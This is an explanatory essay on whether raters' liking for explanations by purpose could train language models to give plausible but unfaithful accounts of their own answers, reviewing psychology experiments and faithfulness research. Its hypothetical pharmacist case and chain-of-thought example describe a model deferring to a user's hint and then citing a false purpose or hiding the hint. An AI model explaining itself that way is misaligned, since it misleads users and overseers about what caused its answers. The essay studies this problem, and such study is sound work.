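# Explanations by purpose and the faithfulness of AI self-explanations: do ratings reward the wrong account?

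## What explanations by purpose, explanations by mechanism and faithful explanations are

An explanation by purpose, or teleological explanation, accounts for something by what it is for, such as "the car stopped to let someone cross." A mechanistic explanation accounts for it by what caused it, such as "the car stopped because the brakes gripped the wheels." Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give both kinds of explanation, sometimes about their own answers. Developers train and evaluate these models partly on ratings, where people or other models standing in for them judge which response is better. People often rate an explanation higher when it mentions a purpose, so such training might push models to explain their answers by purposes that played no part in producing those answers. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each studied parts of this hypothesis,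 but no known experiment tests all of it at once.

### A medicine and a hint

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist asks a language model to choose between two painkillers, A and B, for a patient who takes a blood thinner. The request ends with "probably A?". The model answers A and adds that it chose A "to keep the patient safe".

Because the case is fictional, it can include facts that nobody could learn from a real conversation. The model answers B without the words "probably A?", but with them it answers A, even when the patient's notes also list severe liver disease, which would make A the more dangerous drug. The actual patient has no liver disease, and A happens to be the safer choice because B raises the risk of bleeding.

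Here are three explanations of the model's choice:

- By purpose: "The model chose A to keep the patient safe." This is false, because the danger to the patient made no difference to the choice.
- By mechanism: "The model chose A because the words 'probably A?' made A the likelier output." This is true.
- By counterfactual: "Without the words 'probably A?', the model would have chosen B." This is also true.

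Whether each of these explanations is true depends on the facts of the case, not on whether it cites a purpose or a mechanism. The purpose explanation could be true of a different model that picked the safer drug whichever drug the pharmacist favored. "The model chose A because A came first in the list" is a mechanistic explanation, but it would be false here.

The three labels follow Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), who sorted explanations of driving in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. Their teleological category includes functions as well as an agent's goals, intentions and desires. Their mechanistic category covers statements that, given stable background principles, one thing happened because another did, as when a car stops because it ran out of gas. A mechanistic explanation can therefore be quite shallow. The network example above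 gives an input and its effect but omits everything that happened inside the network in between.

Counterfactual explanations describe how things could have gone differently, and the imagined change can be to the circumstances or to the action itself. Gyevnar and colleagues contrast "if the pedestrians were not crossing the road, the car would not have stopped" with a sentence about the pedestrians the car would have hit had it kept going. The second sentence hints at a purpose for stopping. In the medicine case, a similar sentence would be "Had the model chosen B, the patient might have bled." This is true of the drugs, but it would explain the model's choice only if the prospect of bleeding had influenced the model, which it did not.

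The same fact can have both an explanation by purpose and an explanation by mechanism. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can teach the designers of explainable systems, gives the example of a pen. The pen contains ink because somebody filled it, which Aristotle called an efficient cause, and because pens are for writing, which is a final cause. Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that "why?" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round for physical reasons and for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be round.

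It is an open question whether a model's answer has a purpose, and if so, which one. The model's makers may well have built it to keep patients safe, but that would be a purpose of the whole system and would not show that this choice of A over B served it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes a causal condition that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed for such claims. Roughly, a thing has a function only if it is there because of what it does.

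### The intentional stance

People readily speak of machines as wanting and believing things, and Dennett (1971) gave the best-known account of why that can be sensible. *Intentional Systems* considers someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could in principle follow the program step by step, which Dennett called the design stance, or trace the electrical energy through the circuits, which he called the physical stance. Neither is practical against a good machine. The player can instead work out which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate and the position on the board. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and working out what a rational agent that had them would do.

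Dennett argued in 1971 that it does not matter whether a computer really has beliefs, because the prediction is the same whether one speaks of its desires or its "goal-specifications". *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) made the stronger claim that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. Dennett was willing to apply this strategy even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough.

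On either version, the ascribed goal has to predict what the model does. If the pharmacist ascribes to the model the goal of keeping patients safe, the pharmacist will expect B for the patient with liver disease, and will be wrong. Ascribing the goal of agreeing with whoever asks gives the right prediction. One wrong prediction would not rule out the safety goal, since the model may have overlooked the liver disease. Dennett observed that people whose predictions fail first suppose that the agent lacked some piece of information. But if the model's answers keep following the hint and ignoring the danger over many patients, the explanation "to keep the patient safe" fails even by Dennett's standard, which doesn't require anything in particular inside the machine.

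By the same reasoning, a true explanation by purpose helps predict behavior when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that goals are causes that hold up under such changes. For example, a person who intends to drive home will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed. Anyone who accepts a false purpose for a model's behavior will wrongly expect the model to be that steady.

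### Purpose and justification

"A is the better choice because B raises the risk of bleeding" is a justification, though it looks much like an explanation of what the model did. Miller defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone or anything reached it. In the medicine case, the purpose explanation is a false claim about the model, even though the justification, which is about the drugs, is true.

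Philosophers make the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good, or "normative", reason for it. Her own "motivating" reason is that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cites obesity in Parliament, she gives a sound argument for the tax but a false account of why she acted. The entry also allows for reasons that explain an action without favouring it or motivating the agent, and the hint in the pharmacist's request may be one of these.

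The difference is easy to miss in ordinary sentences. If the model had written "I chose A because B raises the risk of bleeding", it would have stated a correct fact about B but incorrectly claimed that this fact produced the choice. A reader who confirms the pharmacology has verified only the fact. The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments, because many studies of language models ask people to rate reasons why an answer is correct. High ratings in those studies show that people like a good argument for the answer, but not that they like to hear what purpose the answer served.

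### Self-explanation, plausibility and faithfulness

A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) includes both explanations that follow an answer and the reasoning that comes before it. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes out Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13 for the long side, and adds the three sides to reach 30. The text helps the model get the sum right and also looks like a record of how the model got there. Barez and colleagues then imagine adding a false hint to the prompt, saying that the three sides add up to 32. A model may copy the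 32 into its last step and never mention the hint.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. "To keep the patient safe" is plausible but unfaithful. "I went with A because your message suggested it" would be faithful, though a pharmacist might well think less of it. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

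Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's workings, and if they could, they would not need the explanation, so their judgement measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same rule to tests of whether explanations help people do a task. They give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and they perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

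Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it must lose something, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard. It is more useful to ask what an explanation may leave out. Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, but not to put every internal computation into words. Their four requirements are that the stated steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, nothing critical is missing, and the reasoning is sound. They are inconsistent about soundness, which they call not strictly required but then list among jointly necessary conditions. Leaving it out fits the idea of faithfulness better, since a model that accurately reports its bad reasoning has been faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning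 Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, likewise recast faithfulness as an accurate attribution of causality to the model. The medicine explanation fails all of these standards because it leaves out the one factor that decided the answer.

In real cases nobody has the list of hidden facts, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) give an example of one in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan did it to be helpful. When the researchers change the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan did it to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the added word. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing explanations for counterfactual simulatability,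 which means that reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

Such tests are imperfect proxies. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and that deleting a comma can change an answer. If removing the hint "probably A?" changed the answer from A to B on a single run, the change might be noise. Researchers would need repeated runs and comparisons with other small edits to attribute the change to the hint.

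### From ratings to a training signal

To train a model on preferences, developers typically show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of response people pick. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more common. If responses containing "to keep the patient safe" win slightly more comparisons than similar ones without it, the reward model can learn to score responses with the phrase higher. Training can then make the language model use the phrase more often, even if nobody instructs it to mention safety. Ratings can also have an effect without any such training, when a developer uses them to decide which version of a model to release.

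A rater in this process sees the request and the two responses, but not what the model would have answered without "probably A?", so a false purpose can earn the same score as a true one. Cheah and colleagues explain that this is hard to fix with better labels because faithfulness depends on how the particular model behaves when the input changes, so nobody can label examples once and reuse the labels for every model. They also cite work in which training on human feedback improved faithfulness in specific settings without aiming to, so whether such training helps or harms faithfulness has to be measured.

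### The hypothesis in four links

The worry about ratings and purposes is a chain of four claims:

1. Raters favour explanations with purpose content over comparable explanations without it.
2. This preference reaches the signal that developers use to train or evaluate models.
3. Models shaped by that signal produce more purpose content.
4. The purpose content displaces or misstates the real causes of the output.

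The first three could hold while the fourth fails. A model might learn to add a purpose and keep the cause, as in "You suggested A, and I went along with that; the aim is to keep the patient safe." Its explanations would contain more purpose content and still disclose the hint, though the stated aim would need checking too. The stated purposes might also be true, if the model chooses the safer drug whatever the pharmacist hints. Or the purpose content might replace only statements that were already false. A model that used to write, falsely, "because A came first in the list" and now writes "to keep the patient safe" has changed its style of explanation without becoming less faithful.

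The fourth claim can also hold without the other three. Language models first learn from human writing, and people who write about medicines often mention the patient's safety. A model that no rater had scored might produce the same sentence about A, so a false purpose in a self-explanation is not by itself evidence that ratings caused it.

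## How far people prefer explanations by purpose

Psychologists disagree about how widely people look for purposes. Deborah Kelemen argues that young children accept a purpose for almost anything, including rocks and mountains, and that adults never quite lose this tendency, which she calls "promiscuous teleology". Others, including Frank Keil, argue that people look for purposes mainly in tools, living things and behaviour. If Kelemen is right, a language model could win higher ratings by adding a purpose to almost any explanation, whereas if people are more selective, the effect will depend on the subject and on what the rater wants to know.

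Researchers have used three kinds of task to study whether people prefer explanations by purpose. In an acceptance task, people see a single explanation and judge whether it is correct. In a forced choice, they pick between a purpose and a mechanism. In a rating task, they score how good an explanation is. Forced choices most closely resemble the comparisons that developers use to train models, followed by quality ratings. Acceptance is weaker evidence of a preference, because people can accept one explanation without rejecting another. Someone may agree both that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe and that the oxygen is a by-product of photosynthesis, but still pick photosynthesis when offered both.

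### Pointy rocks

The best-known evidence for promiscuous teleology comes from a forced-choice experiment. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, asked American children and adults to choose between explanations for features of prehistoric animals and of natural objects such as rocks. For the rocks, they could answer that bits of material had piled up over a long time or that the rocks were pointy "so that animals won't sit on them". Adults chose purposes for the animals' bodies and physical causes for the rocks. Children under ten chose purposes about as often for the rocks as for the animals. In a second study, Kelemen first told the children how such natural objects form physically, and only the oldest children, the fourth graders, chose the physical answers any more often.

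Kelemen also sees thinking about purposes as useful. Another of her papers, *Function, Goals, and Intention* (Kelemen, 1999), points out that it narrows down the possible reasons an object exists and has its properties, and helps people guess what the object will do next. Learning what a microwave is for is more useful to a child than learning how it heats food.

The adults in the rock study behaved as the selective view predicts. Kelemen's side of the debate therefore needs evidence that adults still tend to prefer explanations by purpose but suppress that tendency. Researchers have looked for this evidence in people whose knowledge of causes has weakened and in people who have no time to use that knowledge.

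### Patients with Alzheimer's disease

Dementia can damage the knowledge adults use to explain why things such as mountains exist. In *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006) asked ten "why" questions of 17 patients with Alzheimer's disease, 12 healthy people of similar age and 12 young adults. For each question, participants had to choose between an explanation by purpose and one by mechanism. Four questions were about things adults normally explain by purpose, such as cars and eyes, and six were about things they normally don't, such as mountains. For the question of why the sun is so bright, the choices were that animals and plants need the light to survive, or that chemical reactions on the sun produce it.

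Patients chose explanations by purpose more often than the other groups did, and the difference was larger for the six questions where a purpose was out of place. They also chose purposes more often than chance for things like cars and eyes, which suggests that they were not just guessing. Lombrozo and Zaitchik concluded that the patients either preferred purposes or had no clear preference between the two answers. A patient who finds both answers equally good will pick the purpose about half the time, which could be far more often than a healthy adult does, even though the patient has no preference.

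The fuller report, *Inferring design* (Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik, 2007), concluded that patients "systematically and promiscuously" prefer explanations by purpose and that the tendency lasts throughout life. The Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist* gives another of the questions, which asked whether there is rain because water condenses in clouds or so that we have water to drink. Patients favoured the second explanation.

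Of the three best-known adult studies supporting Kelemen's view, only this one made people choose between explanations. However, it provides the least evidence about ordinary raters, because dementia affects memory and other abilities as well as knowledge of causes. A patient who can no longer follow an explanation about condensation may choose the one about drinking water because they understand it.

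### Judgments at speed

In *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked healthy undergraduates to judge statements one at a time as "good" or "bad" explanations, under a tight time limit, a looser one or none. The researchers defined "good" as correct, so the task measured acceptance rather than ratings of quality. Students in a hurry accepted more false explanations by purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They made no more mistakes than the others on control items, which included false physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". This suggests that haste made students more likely to accept false explanations by purpose in particular, rather than to say yes to everything.

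Professional scientists showed the same effect. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013), physical scientists judged explanations true or false, either at speed or with no time limit, so this too was an acceptance task. They accepted more unwarranted explanations by purpose at speed, though fewer overall than undergraduates and other members of the public did. In a second study, they did no better than humanities scholars. Long education in general seems to lower acceptance, and specialising in physical science seems to add little.

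Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, replicated the speed effect with 157 psychology students. In a partly new design, hurried students had two seconds to respond to each sentence, while the others had to wait ten seconds before answering. Out of nine false purposes, the hurried students accepted 5.86 on average and the delayed students 4.52, or about half. Because the study compared rushing with enforced waiting, it cannot show how much of the gap came from haste and how much from the extra time to reflect.

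In the same experiment, some students prepared for the test by reading a short text that defined teleology and described appropriate and inappropriate uses of it, and then making up purpose explanations of their own. These students accepted 4.66 false purposes, against 5.55 for students who had read an unrelated text. Davenport and Coley had expected the opposite, because they thought the exercise would put students in a teleological frame of mind. They suggest that the text worked as a warning. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs testing, but if it is right, a page of instructions can noticeably reduce how many false purposes people accept.

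Davenport and Coley also tested whether promiscuous teleology is related to skill at inferring what others think. One proposal is that people treat nature as if someone had designed it because they so readily explain each other's behaviour by intentions. Students' skill at working out what characters in a story believed was almost unrelated to how prone they were to accept false purposes (the correlation was 0.08). This is weak evidence against the proposal, since skill at inferring beliefs is different from a tendency to see minds everywhere.

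Experiments under time pressure show that false purposes come to mind easily and that rejecting them takes some effort. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) cite these experiments, along with a finding that less reflective people accept more explanations by purpose, as signs that such explanations demand less thought. That could matter for paid raters who work through many responses quickly. But participants in these experiments never had to choose between a purpose and a mechanism, so the results do not show that a hurried rater would prefer the purpose.

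### Schooling and culture

If the tendency is part of human nature, it should appear in societies with different religions and schools. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Romani adults in Romania to find out whether people become selective through age alone or because of what they learn. Lombrozo (2018) cites that study and a later one as evidence that adults with more Western schooling are more selective. This supports Kelemen's claim that age alone does not end promiscuous teleology. It also means that a developer's choice of raters could affect how much the raters favour explanations by purpose.

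Rottman and colleagues (2017) studied the teleological bias in China, which they chose for its very different philosophical, religious and historical traditions. They describe the bias as a resilient feature of the human mind. Lombrozo infers from their work that the baseline tendency may be lower in a more secular culture. Researchers have also found that Chinese children endorse purposes for natural phenomena. The tendency therefore isn't unique to Americans, though its strength seems to vary.

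### What people take "why" to ask

"Why are the rocks pointy?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", two senses that Dennett distinguished. Sehrang Joo, Sami Yousif and Frank Keil argue that much of the apparent preference for explanations by purpose comes from how people resolve this ambiguity. On their account, someone who picks a purpose may simply have taken the question to mean "what for?"

In *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, Joo, Yousif and Keil showed 100 American adults "why" questions about animals, artifacts and non-living natural things. For each question, participants chose whether the person asking "really wanted to know" the answer to a "how" question or to a question about purpose. They chose the purpose question 86% of the time for animals and 95% for artifacts. For non-living natural things, such as rocks, they chose the "how" question 87% of the time.

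In a second experiment, another 100 adults read explanations and wrote down the question each one might be answering, without using the word "why". Purpose explanations tended to draw questions about purpose, and mechanistic explanations tended to draw "how" questions, though the match was far from perfect. The researchers scored each person's questions on a scale from −6, if all six were "how" questions, to 6, if all six were about purpose. The average was −1.74 for mechanistic explanations and 1.42 for purpose explanations.

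In the third experiment, another 100 adults saw a picture and had to choose whether they would rather have a question about purpose or a "how" question answered. They were not asked a "why" question or given explanations to judge. They chose the purpose question 75% of the time for animals and 92% of the time for artifacts, but chose the "how" question 80% of the time for non-living natural things. Joo and colleagues infer that people may want information about purposes before they have seen any explanation. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar machine makes coffee, for instance, knows what it will do and how to deal with it, which they may not learn from a description of its valves.

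This account can also explain the speed experiments. Joo and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry choose the information they find most useful, and that with more time they ask whether it explains anything. In *Understanding "Why"*, a later series of experiments with 880 participants, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022) found that people endorsed purpose answers even when the answers were explicitly non-causal. People may therefore accept "so that animals can breathe" as an answer without believing that the animals' needs caused the oxygen.

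The argument suggests a more charitable reading of the pharmacist's high rating in the earlier example. A pharmacist who likes the explanation "to keep the patient safe" may be rewarding the model for saying what drug A is good for, without forming any view about what caused the choice. A reward model would learn the same thing from the rating either way. But if this reading is right, a developer might get different choices by asking "Which response better reports what led to the answer?" instead of asking which response is better.

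### Which mechanism the purpose competes with

The results of a forced choice also depend on which alternative is offered. In the rock study, participants could explain a prehistoric animal's long tail by a purpose, keeping its balance when running, or by a mechanism, having big feathers that stuck out behind its body. The mechanism adds little to the fact that the tail was long, while the purpose explains how the tail helped the animal. Participants who chose the purpose might have just preferred the more informative sentence.

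*Understanding 'How'* (Joo, Yousif and Keil, 2021) divides mechanistic explanations into two kinds. An etiological mechanism describes how something came to be, and a constitutive mechanism describes how it works now. A poster by Joo (2021) illustrates the difference with an owl that can turn its neck almost all the way round. One can ask how the neck came to exist or how the twisting works. A related conference paper by Keil and others gives the constitutive mechanism of a clock, which ticks because a motor turns a gear that moves the hands.

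Joo and colleagues found that people preferred constitutive mechanisms to etiological ones, and that constitutive mechanisms also did better against purposes than etiological ones did. This helps explain why some researchers say people are drawn to purposes and others say they are eager to learn how things work. Someone may prefer "it helps the owl see behind it" to an account of how owls' necks evolved, and still want to know how the neck joints work.

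Language models can also offer both kinds of mechanism. "My training made me inclined to agree with users" describes where a habit came from. "Your message suggested A, and that made me more likely to answer A" is closer to describing how this particular answer came about. If the finding about owls and clocks carries over, people's preference for a purpose such as "to keep the patient safe" should be weaker when the alternative is the second kind of mechanism. An experiment that used only the first kind could therefore exaggerate people's preference for purposes.

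### Motive and method

Crimes are closer than rocks and owls to the case of an agent that makes a choice, because a culprit has a reason for acting and a particular way of doing it. In *I don't know if you did it, but I know why*, Liefgreen, Yousif and colleagues compared explanations of how a culprit committed a crime with explanations of the crime's purpose. In two experiments covering different stages of an investigation, lay people systematically preferred the explanations that gave a motive.

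This extends the preference from animals and tools to human action, and it concerns what people prefer, not just what they accept as true. It does not show that people like purposes for their own sake, because a motive can help an investigator tell one suspect from another, whereas many people might have been able to use the same method. People can also reasonably assume that a deliberate crime had some motive, but it is uncertain whether a language model's stated purpose played any part in its choice.

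### The rater's task

*Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on rated quality. The researchers invented 16 living things and artifacts and told participants the relevant facts about each. For example, a "glenta" is an ocean microorganism that rises to the surface during the day. Light-seeking receptors control its movement, and being at the surface helps it take in oxygen. Participants then rated an explanation of why it rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanation either cited the receptors (a mechanism), the oxygen (a purpose) or the fact that it is a glenta (its category), or was circular. The researchers told participants to rate how good the explanation was, not whether it was true.

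Across the 412 participants in the first experiment, explanations by mechanism averaged 7.07 and explanations by purpose 7.15, a difference well within chance. Both scored much higher than explanations by category (3.56) and circular explanations (1.88). In a second experiment with 496 participants, the averages were 6.95 for mechanism and 7.17 for purpose, again with no reliable difference. The researchers had excluded another 317 people from that experiment for failing a memory check.

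The task that participants expected to do next did change the ratings. In the first experiment, some knew they would have to predict whether a new object had the same feature, using information about its category, its inner causes or its function. In the second, participants played a museum assistant who had to group objects, find out what produced their features or find out what the features were for. The control groups had no extra task.

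| Experiment and task | Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no extra task | 6.76 | 7.22 |
| 1: predict from category | 7.46 | 7.27 |
| 1: predict from causes | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| 1: predict from function | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| 2: no extra task | 6.95 | 7.03 |
| 2: group the objects | 7.38 | 7.23 |
| 2: find what produces the feature | 7.29 | 6.90 |
| 2: find what the feature is for | 6.19 | 7.52 |

Everyone read the same facts, but participants who were going to reason about causes rated mechanisms higher than purposes on average, and those who were going to reason about functions rated purposes higher. The shifts were small, as Vasilyeva and colleagues had expected, because they thought of task effects as adjustments to fairly stable preferences. In a third experiment, the gap was wider in a condition that made causes the useful basis for inference, with mechanisms rated 7.97 and purposes 5.95.

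Joo and colleagues might reply that the task only changed how people understood "why". Vasilyeva and colleagues tried to limit this in their second experiment by stating the contrast, as in "as opposed to not rising", and the shift remained. They acknowledge, however, that stating the contrast leaves some ambiguity. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, "Why does blood circulate, as opposed to not circulating?" still has two good answers, that the heart pumps it and that the body needs oxygen. The two groups' findings fit together well, since a rater's task could help determine which answer the rater is looking for.

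In an earlier conference version of the work, *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo), participants judged how probable various explanations were at the end of the second experiment. The task they had been given had no detectable effect on those judgments, but Vasilyeva and colleagues were reluctant to conclude much because the effect of the task might have worn off by then. Still, ratings of how good an explanation is may depend on different things than ratings of how likely it is to be true, and developers who want accurate self-explanations would need to know which of the two their raters are giving.

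### Adults with time to think

The evidence doesn't show that healthy adults generally prefer explanations by purpose when they can take their time. They choose physical causes when explaining rocks, and they rate a true mechanism about as highly as a true purpose when they know both facts. In the experiments by Vasilyeva and colleagues, the raters with no extra task are perhaps the closest match to someone comparing chatbot responses without a particular use in mind. They rated purposes higher by almost half a point in the first experiment and by less than a tenth of a point in the second. The researchers found no consistent pattern in these groups' results and set them aside.

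The case that people prefer explanations by purpose is stronger for artifacts, animals' bodies and deliberate acts, where people expect "why" to mean "what for". It is stronger still when the competing mechanistic explanation is a dull account of origins. A language model is an artifact and its answers can look like deliberate acts, so the preference may well apply to its explanations, but that depends on how people see the model.

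Raters of self-explanations also lack the causal knowledge that most of these participants had. An adult who rejects "so that animals won't sit on them" knows enough about rocks to find it silly, and Vasilyeva's participants had the causal facts in front of them. A pharmacist reading "to keep the patient safe" does not know what went on in the model. Lombrozo and Zaitchik took their patients' choices as evidence that people accept purposes when they lack the causal knowledge to rule them out, since adults normally explain a thing by its function only when the function helped bring it about. If that holds for healthy people who are uninformed, the preference could be stronger for language models than for rocks or glentas. Patients with dementia are a poor stand-in for such people, and a proper test would give healthy adults a false purpose and a true mechanism for something whose workings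 they do not know.

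## Why a stated purpose makes people less sensitive to mechanism

Someone who values purposes and mechanisms equally may still pay less attention to the mechanism after reading a purpose. In *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo found that when people rated explanations of animals' features, mechanistic detail mattered less to their ratings once an explanation stated a function. They call this the attenuation effect. If people rate a language model's explanations in the same way, the model could state a purpose and give less detail about causes without lowering its ratings much.

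### Large paws on rocky ground

In the first experiment, 201 American adults each read one explanation of a feature of an invented animal, such as the large paws of the "yugren". They rated how satisfying it was on a seven-point scale, assuming it was true. The shortest version attributed the paws to evolution by natural selection. A longer one added that yugrens used to vary in paw size and that those with larger paws reproduced more successfully. The longest also explained that paw size is partly genetic, so large paws became more common over time. About half the participants read a version that also included a function, namely that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground.

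When the explanation gave no function, people found it more satisfying the more detail it had (F(2, 95) = 8.93, p < .001). The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, so a large value is unlikely to arise by chance. When the explanation gave a function, detail had no significant effect (F(2, 95) = 2.40, p = .10), but a sample this small can miss a modest effect. There is better evidence from comparing the two conditions directly, since detail mattered less with a function than without one (F(2, 192) = 6.88, p = .001).

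Explanations that included a function also scored higher overall (p = .03). This gives some support to the idea that adding a purpose raises ratings even when the mechanism stays the same, although the function also made the explanations longer and more informative.

The result could also have been a ceiling effect. Explanations with a function averaged close to 6 out of 7, even when they were short. Participants who had already given a short explanation a 6 would have had little room to rate a longer one higher, however much they cared about detail.

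### Anne's answer and Beth's answer

The second experiment avoided the ceiling by asking people to compare two explanations, since a participant who thinks both are excellent can still say which is better. In one version, Anne explained briefly why "tellops" have thick fur, and Beth explained in more detail why "pomahs" have sharp teeth. The 178 participants reported whose answer was more satisfying, and Liquin and Lombrozo scored their responses from −3, a strong preference for the less detailed answer, to 3, a strong preference for the more detailed one.

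Some participants read the two answers with nothing added. For others, both answers also gave a specific function, such as keeping tellops' bodies warm. A third group read the answers with only the added statement that the feature "serves an important function", and a control group read an extra sentence about how the population had gradually changed.

The average across all groups was 1.53, so people generally preferred the more detailed answer. That preference was 1.80 points weaker among people who read a specific function than among those who read nothing extra. If the groups were about equal in size, the averages would be roughly 0.55 with a specific function and 2.35 with nothing added, so people who read a function still preferred the more detailed answer, but only slightly.

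The control group's preference for detail was not significantly weaker than that of people who read nothing extra, which suggests that extra text alone doesn't weaken the preference. The vague statement about "an important function" did weaken it, by 1.09 points. If this carries over to language models, even a phrase as vague as "to be as helpful as possible" might make raters care less about what caused an answer.

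One objection is that a stated function already lets people guess the mechanism. Natural selection works through functions, so someone who learns that large paws help with balance can guess much of the evolutionary story, and the extra detail tells them little. Liquin and Lombrozo tested this with explanations that cited a gene and the proteins it affects, which nobody could guess from the function. Participants preferred the more detailed explanation by 0.92 points on average when no function was given, but by only 0.02 when one was.

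This follow-up is closer to the case of a language model because it concerns a feature's immediate causes rather than its distant history. It also comes closest to showing that a purpose can cancel the value of detail altogether. However, the detail was largely invented names such as "keinopin" and "meinase", and people liked it less than the evolutionary detail to begin with. "Your message suggested A" would mean more to a pharmacist than "keinopin" meant to these participants.

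### Structure-function fit

If people rely less on mechanism when they have a function, they must be judging the explanation by something else. Liquin and Lombrozo propose that they use structure-function fit, or how well a thing's form appears to suit the function. They give the example of the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar that uses its long, thin middle finger to pull grubs out of logs. According to a local legend, it uses the finger to cut the aortic vein of sleeping people. A long, thin finger looks suited to either job, so someone who relied on fit alone could believe the legend.

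Fit is still reasonable evidence of purpose, because natural selection and human design both tend to produce forms that suit their functions. A wing, for example, is unlikely to be aerodynamic by accident. But noses also fit glasses well, because people designed glasses to sit on noses. A person has to know that noses came first in order to reject the claim that they are for holding up glasses.

The third experiment tested whether fit predicts what people prefer. Its 161 participants compared explanations as before, but some of the functions now suited the feature badly. For example, yugrens might have large paws for balancing on rocky ground or, less plausibly, for detecting nearby predators. Stating a function again weakened the preference for detail, by 1.19 points. Participants who had read functions then rated how well each one fitted its feature. Their preference for the more detailed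 explanation rose by 0.28 points for every point by which its function was rated a better fit than the other explanation's.

Differences in fit accounted for 23% of the variation in preferences. Fit also predicted preferences better than how good the feature or the function seemed, or how much the function would help an animal survive, reproduce or attract mates. Its advantage over the goodness of the feature was less certain, appearing in only 66% of the samples redrawn from the data.

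In the fourth experiment, 141 people read about features with meaningless names, such as "gleebling loozoids". They had no way to know whether gleebling loozoids are good for balancing on rocks, but their ratings of the fit still predicted which explanation they preferred. This relationship disappeared when Liquin and Lombrozo shuffled the ratings among people who had judged the same item, although it had survived the same shuffling in the third experiment. The researchers infer that each participant in the fourth experiment imagined their own version of the feature and judged how well that fit.

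In the fourth experiment, functions did not significantly weaken the preference for detail. The difference between the two experiments could be due to chance, so it does not show that the weakening requires a feature people can picture.

### False purposes that fit

The fifth experiment tested whether fit leads people to accept false purposes. The 171 participants judged whether each of 100 sentences was true or false, and 30 of the sentences gave unwarranted purposes for natural phenomena. Some had about four seconds per sentence, and others had no time limit. The participants later rated the fit between each phenomenon and its supposed function.

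On average, participants accepted 52% of the unwarranted purposes and were more likely to accept those with a better fit. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 for people in a hurry and 2.1 for people with unlimited time. (The paper describes these as increases of 163% and 206% in probability, but its coefficients are for odds.) In one sentence, particles collide "in order to produce chemical reactions". Particles don't collide for that reason, but collisions do produce reactions, so participants rated the fit at nearly 6 out of 7.

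Having more time made people accept fewer false purposes, but it did not make them rely less on fit. Fit predicted answers more strongly when people could take their time, perhaps because hurried answers are noisier. Unlike in the earlier studies of speeded judgment, haste raised errors on the other sentences about as much as on the false purposes. Giving raters more time might therefore help a developer get fewer mistakes of every kind, but raters might still favor the purposes that sound most fitting.

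These results are correlational, so people might have decided that an explanation was good and then rated its fit highly to match. Liquin and Lombrozo think this is unlikely because participants rated the fit without seeing the explanation again, and time pressure changed how many explanations they accepted but not how they rated fit.

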